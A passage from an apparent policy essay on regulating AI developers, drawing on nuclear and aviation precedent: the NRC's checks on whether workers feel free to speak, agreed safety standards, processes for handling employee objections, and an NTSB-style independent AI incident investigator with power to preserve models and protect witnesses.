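A regulator can also check whether workers feel free to speak. In 2026 inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found a "chilled work environment" at the nuclear company Holtec, and the agency sent the company a formal letter about it (NRC, 2026). No American agency checks this at AI developers, although doing so would require much less knowledge of AI than judging a model. The NRC's own survey results suggest that it is easier for a regulator to demand openness from a company than to achieve it among its own staff.

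#### Agreed safety standards

When there is an agreed standard, an employee can report a breach of it instead of arguing over whose judgement is right. Tyler Shultz could tell New York officials that the rules for laboratory testing had been violated. Boisjoly had no such rule to cite, because NASA's launch criteria set no temperature limit for the joint. If the criteria had included the 53-degree limit, Mulloy would have needed a waiver, and the dispute would have had to go to more senior officials.

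AI developers write most of their own standards, whereas Boeing has to follow FAA rules that it can't rewrite. SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the standards they write, but a company can still drop a test from the next version of its framework.

Nuclear and aviation standards, however, came from many accidents and decades of experience with machines that change slowly. A fixed list of tests for AI models could be obsolete within a year, and a dangerous model could pass every test on it. For now, regulators might do better to standardise how developers handle objections. OpenAI could adopt the NRC's process, in which the objector helps choose the review panel, receives a written answer and can appeal, even if no one agreed on how safe a model must be. The process would have to take days, and its reviewers would need protection that civil servants have and most technology workers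 lack, because their rulings would affect their own employer's revenue.

#### An independent investigator

After an air accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes charge of the evidence and publishes what it finds. It doesn't punish anyone, and by law its conclusions about the cause can't be used in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to fear helping it. METR and Redwood Research saw OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave them access. California can demand more in court, but a lawsuit gives OpenAI's lawyers good reason to tell employees to say little.

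An AI incident board would have to work faster than its aviation counterpart. Wreckage stays where it is, and airlines can ground an aircraft type during an investigation. An AI developer, however, may replace the model that caused an incident, or use it to help build the next model, before investigators understand what happened. Investigators would need the right to preserve the model and its logs from the first day.

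AI investigators would also still need insiders. The Rogers Commission had presidential authority and could question anyone at NASA, but it did not learn plainly that Thiokol had recommended against the launch until McDonald spoke up. Thiokol then demoted him, and reversed the demotion only under pressure from Congress. An AI investigator would need its own power to protect a witness, particularly one whose employer has no government contract to lose.
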